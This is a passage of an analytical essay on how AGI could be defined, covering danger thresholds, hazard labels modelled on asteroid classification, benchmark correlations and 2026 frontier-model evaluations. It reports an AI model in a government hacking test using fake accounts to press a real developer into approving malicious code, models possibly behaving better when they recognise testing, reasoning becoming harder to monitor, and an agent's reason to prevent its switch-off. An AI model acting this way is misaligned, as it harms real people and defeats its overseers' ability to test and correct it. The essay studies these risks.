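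Suppose there are 100 systems, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. On average, flagging them all produces 95 false alarms, and flagging none misses five dangerous systems. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the five misses are as bad as 495 false alarms, so we should flag every system. If a miss is only four times as bad, the five misses are as bad as 20 false alarms, so we should flag none, even though the evidence about the systems is the same.

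The rule assumes that a flag prevents the whole harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, but it rises to about 2% if precautions would prevent only half the harm. The rule also becomes useless if a miss is enormously worse than a false alarm. Someone who considers a miss 999,999 times as bad should flag anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, which could include a lot of ordinary software.

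To use the rule in a definition of AGI, we could estimate the probability that systems at each level of capability are dangerous, and put the threshold where that probability becomes too high. The probabilities below are invented.

| Score on a test of general capability | Probability that a system is dangerous | Flag if a miss costs 99? | Flag if a miss costs 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5% | No | No |
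| 70 | 3% | Yes | No |
| 80 | 12% | Yes | No |
| 90 | 35% | Yes | Yes |

If these were the only possible scores, an official who put the harm of a miss at 99 could define AGI as a system that scores at least 70. As with drink-driving limits, danger is the reason for choosing 70, but only the score appears in the definition.

The same reasoning can't justify making danger part of the definition. Of the systems that score 70, 97% are harmless. The harm that a missed dangerous system could do is a reason to include them anyway, since nobody can tell in advance which systems are dangerous. A definition that required danger would exclude every harmless one. Officials could still call every system that scores 70 an AGI as a precaution, but under that definition they would be wrong 97% of the time.

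Douglas similarly argues that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence we demand, but aren't evidence about what is true. A pathologist's dislike of dioxin shouldn't lead them to see tumours that aren't there. Likewise, the severity of a possible disaster can be a reason to take precautions with a model, but it doesn't make the model more likely to cause one.

Some philosophers think scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do about them. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, so the scientist still faces the same kind of decision. That reply is debatable, because someone can estimate a probability without treating the estimate as settled. But a definition of AGI has to give a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold. Testers can also publish the scores and probabilities,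 so that people who disagree about how serious the errors would be can set their own thresholds.

### Four objections

If the definition of AGI includes danger, "AGI is dangerous" becomes true by definition. A company could truthfully say that it had built no AGI because its system was harmless, while its critics truthfully said that every AGI is dangerous, and we would not know from these two statements whether to worry. A defender of the definition can reply that "poisons are harmful" is also true by definition, yet toxicologists still have to find out which substances are poisons and at what dose. Researchers could similarly investigate which systems are AGIs.

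This reply shows that the definition is workable, but it doesn't remove the confusion. Most people who hear that AGI is dangerous will take it as a discovery about powerful machines rather than part of the definition. A danger-based threshold mostly avoids this problem, since a harmless system can be above it. The term "prepotent AI" avoids it too, because Critch and Krueger include loss of control in the definition but leave open whether humanity survives.

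Another difficulty is that hazard depends on the world outside the system. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw to break into the software most hospitals use. Once the hospitals fix the flaw, the model may be harmless, although nobody has changed it. Critch and Krueger accept that a system can become prepotent after its release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* allows whether a system counts as frontier AI to depend on its tools, permissions and operating environment.

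Part of the answer is to fix the conditions under which we judge a system. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Similarly, we call cyanide a poison even in a hospital that stocks the antidote. The definition could also name the defences it assumes, such as those in place on a particular date. But under fixed conditions, testers mainly measure capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, so testers would still miss some dangerous systems.

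Probably the most important practical objection is that a developer could deny having built an AGI by claiming that its system is safe. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, announce that the model is therefore not an AGI, and avoid any precautions the label was supposed to bring. The company would also have a financial reason to believe that its model is safe.

Testers who assume misuse can ignore a model's refusals and assess what it could do without them. Under the error-cost rule, if a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed danger as 99, a company that is 95% sure its system is harmless still has to accept the flag, because a 5% chance of danger is above the 1% threshold. To reject the flag, the company would need to be at least 99% sure, and someone independent would have to check its evidence.

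Regulators can give a company credit for making its system safe when they decide what precautions to require, so this need not be as hard on the company as it seems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes capability thresholds as letting a developer go ahead with a model above the threshold if its safeguards are good enough. A company whose system counted as an AGI would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate, which it could do without denying that it had built an AGI.

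If danger were enough to make something an AGI, a narrow but dangerous tool would wrongly count as general. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

The obvious reply is to require both generality and danger. Anderljung and colleagues do this by restricting frontier AI to foundation models, and they recommend more targeted rules for dangerous narrow tools. The combined definition gives sensible results, but it weakens part of the argument for including danger. The objection to other definitions was that they miss dangerous systems, and this one excludes the toxin finder by design. If people need a separate warning for narrow tools anyway, they can't rely on "AGI" alone to know when to take precautions, and it is less clear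 why the term has to be a warning at all.

A defender can answer that one alarm doesn't have to cover every danger, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't detect carbon monoxide. General systems may warrant a separate alarm because their dangers are harder to foresee. Someone who builds a tool to find toxins knows what to worry about, but the developers of a general model may learn what it can do only after they release it. This is a good reason to watch general systems closely. A capability threshold chosen with danger in mind would prompt that scrutiny without requiring anyone to prove that a particular system was dangerous before calling it an AGI.

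### The four test systems under a danger requirement

The answers again depend on which version of the requirement we use. The last column assumes that an AGI must be general as well as dangerous.

| System | AGI must transform the world | AGI must have effects nobody can stop | AGI must have a dangerous ability | AGI must be general and have a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only answers questions | Possibly | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
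| Same model as an agent with tools | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Protein-design tool | Possibly | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Robotic lawn mower | No | No | No | No |

The question-answering model qualifies in the last two columns, even though it acts only when asked, because it could help someone make a weapon. Its effects are less likely to be unstoppable than the agent's, because the agent might copy itself or work around attempts to shut it down. But a person could still use the model's answers to start a pandemic that nobody could contain.

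The protein-design tool might transform the world if it sped up medicine enough. Karnofsky would accept that his term then covers the tool, because he wanted it to include systems that aren't AGIs. The lawn mower's blades could injure a child, so it belongs in the third column unless "dangerous" means capable of severe harm to the public.

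## The case for separate labels, or for dropping the term

If an AGI must be both general and dangerous, people need another warning for a narrow but dangerous protein-design tool and another name for a harmless general system. One solution is for "AGI" to mean general capability, with separate labels or scores for danger and autonomy. A more drastic one is to stop using "AGI" in serious work and discuss particular capabilities instead.

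### How astronomers label dangerous asteroids

The definition of an asteroid doesn't mention danger. Nor does the definition of a near-Earth asteroid, which is one whose orbit brings it within 1.3 astronomical units of the Sun. (One unit is roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun.) NASA's *NEO Groups* divides these asteroids into four groups by their orbits alone. It reserves a separate label, "potentially hazardous asteroid", for those that meet two conditions:

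- The asteroid's orbit comes within 0.05 astronomical units of the Earth's orbit, or about 7.5 million kilometres.
- Its absolute magnitude is 22.0 or less. This is a standard measure of brightness, on which lower numbers mean brighter objects.

The distance is between the two orbits, not between the asteroid and the Earth on any particular day, so the orbits can cross without the asteroid and the Earth ever meeting.

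Brightness stands in for size because, as Asteroid Day's *What are Potentially Hazardous Asteroids* explains, astronomers usually know an asteroid's size only very broadly. They estimate it with this formula, where H is the absolute magnitude and albedo is the share of sunlight the asteroid reflects:

diameter in km = (1329 / √albedo) × 10^(−H/5)

An asteroid with an albedo of 14% and a magnitude of 22 is about 140 metres wide. But asteroids vary in how much light they reflect. One that is 200 metres wide and reflects only 5% of sunlight has a magnitude of about 22.4, so it does not get the label. One that is 110 metres wide and reflects 25% has a magnitude of about 21.9, so it can qualify. Astronomers accept such mistakes because they can apply the rule to thousands of distant objects. In February 2025, about 2,500 of some 37,500 known near-Earth objects, or one in fifteen, had the label,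 according to Live Science's *Potentially hazardous asteroids*.

The label doesn't mean a collision is likely. ESA's *Definitions & Assumptions* describes a separate measure of risk, the Palermo scale, which compares the chance of a particular impact with the chance of a random impact at least as powerful over the same period. A score of 2 means the particular impact is a hundred times more likely.

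Decisions about when to act depend on still other thresholds. *Near-Earth Object*, from the United Nations office for disaster risk (UNDRR), lists a 1% chance of impact for a warning and 10% for planning on the ground, along with a minimum size of about 10 metres and a period of 20 years. An asteroid too small to be "potentially hazardous" can therefore prompt a warning. This happened in early 2025, when astronomers briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 above 1%. Orbital Radar's *Potentially Hazardous Asteroids* includes it in a list of hazardous asteroids, despite giving its width as 55 metres.

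### What an AI version would need

An AI version would separate the same decisions.

| Decision | Asteroids | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs to the class? | Orbits that come close enough to the Sun | Systems with enough general capability |
| Is serious harm possible? | Orbit passes close to the Earth's | System could do serious harm if someone misused it or it pursued the wrong goals |
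| How bad could it be? | Brightness, as a proxy for size | Score on a test of a dangerous skill, as a proxy for harm outside the test |
| How likely is it now? | Probability and date of impact | Propensities, safeguards and who has access |
| When should people act? | 1% for a warning, 10% for planning | Thresholds for restricting access or delaying release |

The language model that only answers questions would be an AGI with a hazard label. If it were run as an agent, it would also get an autonomy label. The protein-design tool would have the hazard label without being an AGI, and the lawn mower would have only the autonomy label.

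OpenAI already gives its models a hazard label. Its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. The policy seems to have had some effect. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access and strengthened monitoring in July, when early tests suggested that Astra might reach the threshold. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused the model about a month before its release because it had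 triggered safety protocols.

At a briefing for the same launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether the welcome was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI could support the cybersecurity rating with test results, but Brockman offered no test for AGI. This is good evidence that a hazard label can work while people still disagree about what AGI is.

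OpenAI's rating of Astra is weaker evidence that a hazard label keeps anyone safe. OpenAI built the model, rated it and then released it, whereas NASA has no commercial interest in asteroids. A hazard label also covers only the hazards that someone thought to list. In the same document as the rating, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become much less useful for monitoring the model, a safety problem that a test of hacking skill would miss.

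People may also ignore a second label. A busy reader who learns that AGI has arrived may not read about a company's risk categories. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) did fit both into its headline, but that is only one example. The label can still be useful if rules require precautions for models that carry it, because engineers have to follow those rules whether or not the public has heard of them. The label also needs to be selective. "Potentially hazardous" is informative partly because fourteen out of fifteen near-Earth objects don't qualify. If every leading AI model had the same hazard label, officials would need several grades of it to decide which models to deal with first.

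### Several scores instead of one

Burnell and colleagues recommend a profile of ten mental abilities that has no overall score and leaves out propensities. A profile meant to reveal danger would need to include propensities and separate scores for dangerous skills.

The lack of a single answer, which is the objection to using several scores, can be an advantage when deciding on precautions. For example, two systems might have the following scores out of 100, under a rule that requires safeguards for any skill scoring 80 or more.

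| System | Cyberattack | Virology | AI research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under the rule, System A needs protection against hackers but no special safeguards for biology. System B needs no safeguards even though its average is higher, so an official who saw only the averages would worry about the wrong system.

A profile of abilities is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether AGI has arrived. It can produce a yes or no if people agree on a minimum for every ability, such as the score of the median adult, but choosing those minimums reopens much of the original argument about the definition.

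### National security without "AGI"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats advanced AI as a national security problem and calls the term AGI "not very useful", mainly because AI's abilities are so uneven. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, so there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. A government that waited for that moment could overlook a system that was already a threat.

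Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that policy depend instead on three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. These call for different responses. If a model has expert knowledge of viruses, its developer should verify customers' identities and keep private the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it can do), because nobody can recall them after publication. If AI can do AI research without people, it could improve faster than anyone can control, or give one country overwhelming power. For this, they propose deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's most destabilising projects. An official who knew only that a system was an AGI wouldn't know which response it needed.

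They do keep the term "superintelligence", which they define once as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all *cognitive* tasks and elsewhere as systems vastly more capable at virtually all tasks. A brilliant system that couldn't fold clothes might meet the first definition but not the second. The same problem counted against the term AGI, although it may matter less for a system so far ahead of people.

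Hendrycks and Schmidt co-authored *A Definition of AGI* later in 2025. Despite the apparent change of mind, the two papers can be consistent if one measures general ability and the other identifies dangerous capabilities. The strategy paper objects to an "unspecified threshold" for AGI, and the later paper specifies one. It also leaves out physical skills, so folding clothes no longer matters. Separately from AGI, it defines "Cyberwarfare AI", "Pandemic AI" and "Recursive AI", which correspond closely to the three capabilities in the strategy paper and could arrive before or after AGI. Together, the papers support defining AGI without reference to danger and using separate labels for hazardous capabilities.

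Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AGI may become the most significant technological development in history. But if the most dangerous kinds of AI can come before AGI, it isn't obvious why matching a well-educated adult would be so significant. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who also signed the definition, said in February 2026 that the idea of AGI reaching human level was now "meaningless". According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), his reason was that systems will be very weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands, and he called for careful scientific evaluation of their risks and capabilities.

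### AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the arrival of AGI would be an event anyone could act on. Their May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Anyone who saw the bomb explode could tell that it worked, and it soon changed world politics. They expect AGI to have no such obvious moment and no such immediate effect, because businesses and institutions take decades to adapt to a new technology.

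They find a flaw in each of three ways to define AGI:

- A definition based on effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, describes the world as much as the machine. AI can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people, however able it is.
- A definition based on inner workings, such as whether a system really understands causes, is hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe them.
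- A definition based on test results encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people confuse capability with power, by which they mean a system's ability to change its surroundings. A model that understands banking perfectly can't move money without access to an account. People can keep control by limiting what capable systems are allowed to do, so no particular level of capability marks the point at which people lose control.

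This argument is weakest when nobody controls the surroundings. If a developer publishes a model's weights, any user can connect the model to tools and accounts, and the developer can't undo that. A threshold can also be useful even when nothing changes suddenly at that point. People don't mature overnight at eighteen, but a minimum age for signing contracts is still helpful. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold shows that a level of capability can give a company a reason to act.

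That threshold, however, concerns one dangerous skill, not AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of AI that can repeatedly improve itself, and point out that this ability could arrive long before or after AGI. That ability is close to the third capability in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts much faster change than they do. People who disagree about the speed of change can still agree that "AGI" is the wrong thing to watch.

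### AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the field's main aim. They describe six problems in AI research that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People who use the same word wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Researchers with a vague target can interpret almost any result as progress.
- They present choices about society as purely technical ones.
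- A goal can catch on through money, fashion or luck without having much merit.
- Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Affected communities and experts from other fields have little say.

They recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They concede that a better definition might solve some of these problems. For example, they credit Morris and colleagues with being open about disagreements over AGI. But they think the word has cultural associations that no definition can remove, and that these let people imagine paradise or disaster and use those visions to ask for more money and power.

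If they are right about those associations, hazard labels won't be enough, because people will keep reading hopes and fears into "AGI" itself. But disagreement about what "AGI" means doesn't by itself justify dropping the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that disputes about the meaning of "privacy" are useful because they let the concept adapt as society changes. The case against "AGI" therefore depends on whether the harm from the hype outweighs the term's benefits.

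### What happens to an abandoned word

Careful people who stop using the term can't make everyone else stop. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI* (2025). About a year later, Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era. In Sequoia Capital's *2026*, the investment firm announced that "AGI is here, now" while admitting that a definition had proved elusive. The consultancy Forrester made a similar announcement in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), using a definition it had published 13 months earlier.

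If researchers abandon the term, the public will hear about AGI mainly from people with a commercial interest in it. But researchers haven't done very well so far at keeping its meaning clear. Sequoia Capital recalls that when it asked some leading researchers how they defined AGI, they said they each had their own definition but would know it when they saw it.

Dropping the term "AGI" is easier for some groups than for others. A safety team can leave it out of its rules and lose nothing, as long as it tests for the capabilities it is worried about. Researchers who talk to the public will find the term harder to avoid, because people will keep asking whether AGI has arrived. They can answer by saying which definition they are using and what the system can do, and then say separately whether it is dangerous.

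## Do capability, autonomy and danger come apart in real systems?

If capability, autonomy and danger always rose together, the choice of definition would matter little, and people could infer a system's danger from its capability without a separate warning. But if systems often have one without the others, each definition covers different systems, and an official who watches for the wrong property could miss a threat or restrict something harmless.

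Even if capability and danger always increased together, defining AGI by one wouldn't be equivalent to defining it by the other. Suppose every gain in general capability brought an equal gain in hacking skill, serious harm became feasible at a score of 60, and AGI required a score of 80. Every AGI would then be dangerous, but the first dangerous systems would score below 80 and so wouldn't be AGI.

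### Intelligence and goals

The best-known argument that capability and danger can vary independently is Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. A machine better at chemistry than any living chemist might have as its only final goal curing malaria or making as much blue paint as possible, and a test of its chemistry skills wouldn't show which.

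The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. The goals of real systems aren't a random sample of all possible goals, because engineers choose how to train a model and customers have little use for one that ignores them. Someone can accept the thesis and still expect most capable systems to be harmless, but they can't assume that enough intelligence guarantees either kindness or hostility.

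Bostrom also argued that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. This is called *instrumental convergence*. Suppose an agent's only goal is to scan a million pages, and it can scan 10,000 a day, so it needs 100 days. If its owner plans to switch it off after 60 days, it will scan only 600,000 pages, so it has a reason to prevent the switch-off. An agent with a different goal, such as counting birds, would have the same reason.

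If the library had 500,000 pages, the agent would finish in 50 days and the switch-off wouldn't matter to it. It also wouldn't matter to a model that answers a question and stops. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that pursue open-ended or very long projects, which gives some support to worries about autonomy. Capability determines whether the agent could prevent the switch-off, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to.

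Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe relies on two meanings of "intelligence". They state the case like this:

- AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- AI is therefore a threat to the existence of humanity.

According to Müller and Cannon, the claim about losing control needs *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth pursuing. The claim about goals needs only *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it keeps one meaning throughout, they think at least one premise is false. They accept that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage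 if people design or use it badly.

One reply is that instrumental intelligence is enough for humans to lose control. A system can outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it without questioning its goal, just as Critch and Krueger's virus can kill an animal without understanding it. Another reply is that thinking about a goal may not change it. If the only standard a system has for judging its goal is the goal itself, it will usually keep that goal. People do change their values by reflecting on them, but they typically have several values that conflict.

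These replies probably answer the objection that the argument is invalid, but they don't show that its premises are true. The distinction between instrumental intelligence and good judgment about goals still matters for defining AGI. Legg and Hutter's formula measures instrumental intelligence, since someone else chooses the rewards. If AGI instead required good judgment about goals, a machine that pursued a monstrous goal brilliantly might not qualify, and AGI would look safer even though such machines would be just as dangerous.

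### Do test scores rise together?

We can only learn which combinations of capability, autonomy and danger developers have built by measuring real systems. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of chat models to see whether common safety tests measured anything other than general capability. They checked how closely the models' safety results tracked their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability.

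Ren and colleagues concluded that many of the tests were largely measuring capability, not that more capable models are safer. For example, a model that fails a test of truthfulness mainly because it doesn't know the facts will do better once it has learned more of them, even if it is no more honest. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". They also warned that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good. A test that graded models by tossing a coin would have almost no correlation with capability either.

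These results describe models and tests from 2024, but the problem is still relevant because a correlation between "safety" and capability is informative only if the safety test measures safety.

The evidence that different *capabilities* rise together is stronger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different tests rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* likewise reports that scores on 14 tests were strongly and positively correlated across 39 models from 2019 to 2025.

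In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the patterns behind such correlations. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then looks for further patterns in the remaining variation. The first weighted sum, called the main component, accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on science questions also tended to do well on coding and mathematics.

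The next component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude", the name of Anthropic's models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

GPT-5 scored among the lowest on this component, below a version of Claude from June 2024. Because the component excludes differences in general capability, the scores show that the Claude models were better at office work than their general level would suggest, not that the older model was better at it than GPT-5. The component is the closest thing in the data to a separate ability to act independently, and it is small.

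Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers work on separately because customers want all of them. Similarly, pupils who do well in French might also do well in chemistry because of a shared talent or because their parents pay for tutors in both, and their marks alone wouldn't show which. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

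Correlations can also look strong simply because the models come from different years. Suppose a company releases three models a year for three years. Each year's models beat all the earlier ones at both mathematics and long projects, but within each year the best at mathematics is the worst at long projects. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is:

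1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8 in each year (4 + 0 + 4), or 24 altogether, so the overall correlation is 1 − 144/720 = 0.8. Within any single year, the two rankings are exact opposites and the correlation is −1, so 0.8 would badly mislead someone choosing among this year's models.

Epoch AI warns that this effect helps explain some high correlations involving METR's measure of task length, which is the closest of these tests to a measure of autonomy. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) compared this measure with a general capability score built from many tests. The combined score predicted task length better than a typical single test, which accounted for 62% of the variation. Some single tests did better than the combined score,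 but they had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so this may have been chance.

The ability to finish long tasks therefore seems to rise with general capability, at least across several years of models. If AGI only has to be *able* to work alone, the same general models will often meet both a capability definition and an autonomy definition. These figures are of little help if AGI must actually be working alone, because whether a model does so depends on its set-up and its operator.

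Forecasters expect a long delay between machines being able to do all human work and machines actually doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires people to put the machines to work. Rephrasing a question can shift such forecasts by 10 to 15 years, much less than the 69-year gap here. Because the survey dates from 2023, the gap is now more useful than the dates themselves.

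### Removing one dangerous skill

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came close to leading Western models on popular tests, according to The Decoder. It was much weaker at hacking. British and American government testers used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

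Refusals didn't lower the American models' scores, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards didn't block its attempts either. The difference in scores therefore reflects capability rather than willingness to help. K3 was also weak at mathematics, so hacking may not have been the only area where it lagged, and the popular tests may have overstated its general capability.

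In October, Moonshot tried to separate capability from danger. It released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run or alter it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing.

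A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal therefore prevented 9.5 percentage points of a 57.2-point increase, or about a sixth. The released model failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one (19% instead of 9.5%), but it was still far better at hacking than K3.

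General coding ability kept improving. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's own test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for the released K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The removal therefore left a strong general model, but we can't tell whether it lowered these coding scores, or by how much, because the filtered and unfiltered versions were compared only on hacking.

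Maier points out that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. The skill came with broad coding data, since learning how programs work also teaches a good deal about how they can fail. This plausibly explains why removing the security material had a limited effect.

K3.1 Pro soon caught up with Claude Mythos 5, which its predecessor's generation couldn't match. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks with stronger defences than in earlier tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three of these networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest one. The gap between general ability and hacking skill that testers saw in July had therefore narrowed a great deal within months, despite an attempt to hold back hacking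 skill.

Hacking involves more than one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an attack that uses it. From about fifteen tests, mostly of writing attacks, it estimated that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Companies that used the model reported many more flaws, but they had also spent much more on the search. In the heavily audited code of curl, a tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A single score for "cyber danger" could hide the difference between these two skills, much as a single score for general capability can hide a weakness in hacking.

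### What models do with their abilities

A model's skills don't determine how it will behave. Claude Mythos 5 is a good example. AISI gave it a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

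In the other 34 runs, the model stayed within the exercise. Its capability can't explain the difference, because every run used the same model. To measure its propensity, a tester has to run it many times and count how often it goes outside the exercise. The resulting rate, here about one run in five, applies only to similar conditions.

Newer models behaved better in these tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is better training, which would mean that developers can make models both more capable and less prone to this conduct, as the orthogonality thesis allows. The other is that newer models more often recognised that they were being tested. If so, they could behave worse outside tests than in them, and their tendency towards this conduct could become harder to measure as they become more capable.

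In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment of its models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They questioned its methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review was more a judgment of its argument than a new test of the models.

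If a model poses little risk only because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the risk can rise even if its propensity to attempt harm stays the same. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one task out of 1,000 and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. It does serious harm once in 100,000 tasks. If a more capable model makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, it does serious harm once in 2,000 tasks, fifty times as often. To return the risk to its earlier level, its developers would have to reduce the attempts to one in 50,000 tasks. Capability and propensity can therefore be independent even though the risk depends on both.

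The developers also can't assume that capabilities and propensities will change gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant ones "might change suddenly with scale".

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how far AI could automate AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. A definition that required high risk would apply too late to provide that warning.

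### What a correlation can show about a definition

Two properties can always occur together and still be different. In Quine's example, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, but "creature with a heart" doesn't mean "creature with kidneys". Similarly, even if every capable AI system so far had been dangerous, that alone wouldn't make danger part of what "AGI" means.

If dangerous skills nearly always come with general capability, a capability threshold will catch most dangerous general models, and adding danger to the definition will rarely change which systems count as AGI. But even a correlation of 0.8 between capability and a measure of danger would leave 36% of the variation in danger unexplained (1 − 0.8²), and the systems that matter most could be among those whose capability is a poor guide to their danger.

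Epoch AI's sample also makes capability, generality and danger look more closely linked than they are across AI as a whole. The data come from models whose developers were mostly trying to make them good at everything. A protein-design tool wouldn't appear in such data, because it can't take a mathematics exam or fix a program. Neither would AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go but couldn't do anything else.

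Developers can also change how closely capability and autonomy are linked, and a definition of AGI may give them a reason to. If the definition required autonomy and the AGI label brought burdensome duties, a company might build a model that was excellent at answering questions but couldn't sustain a long project, even if more capable models had generally handled longer tasks in the past.

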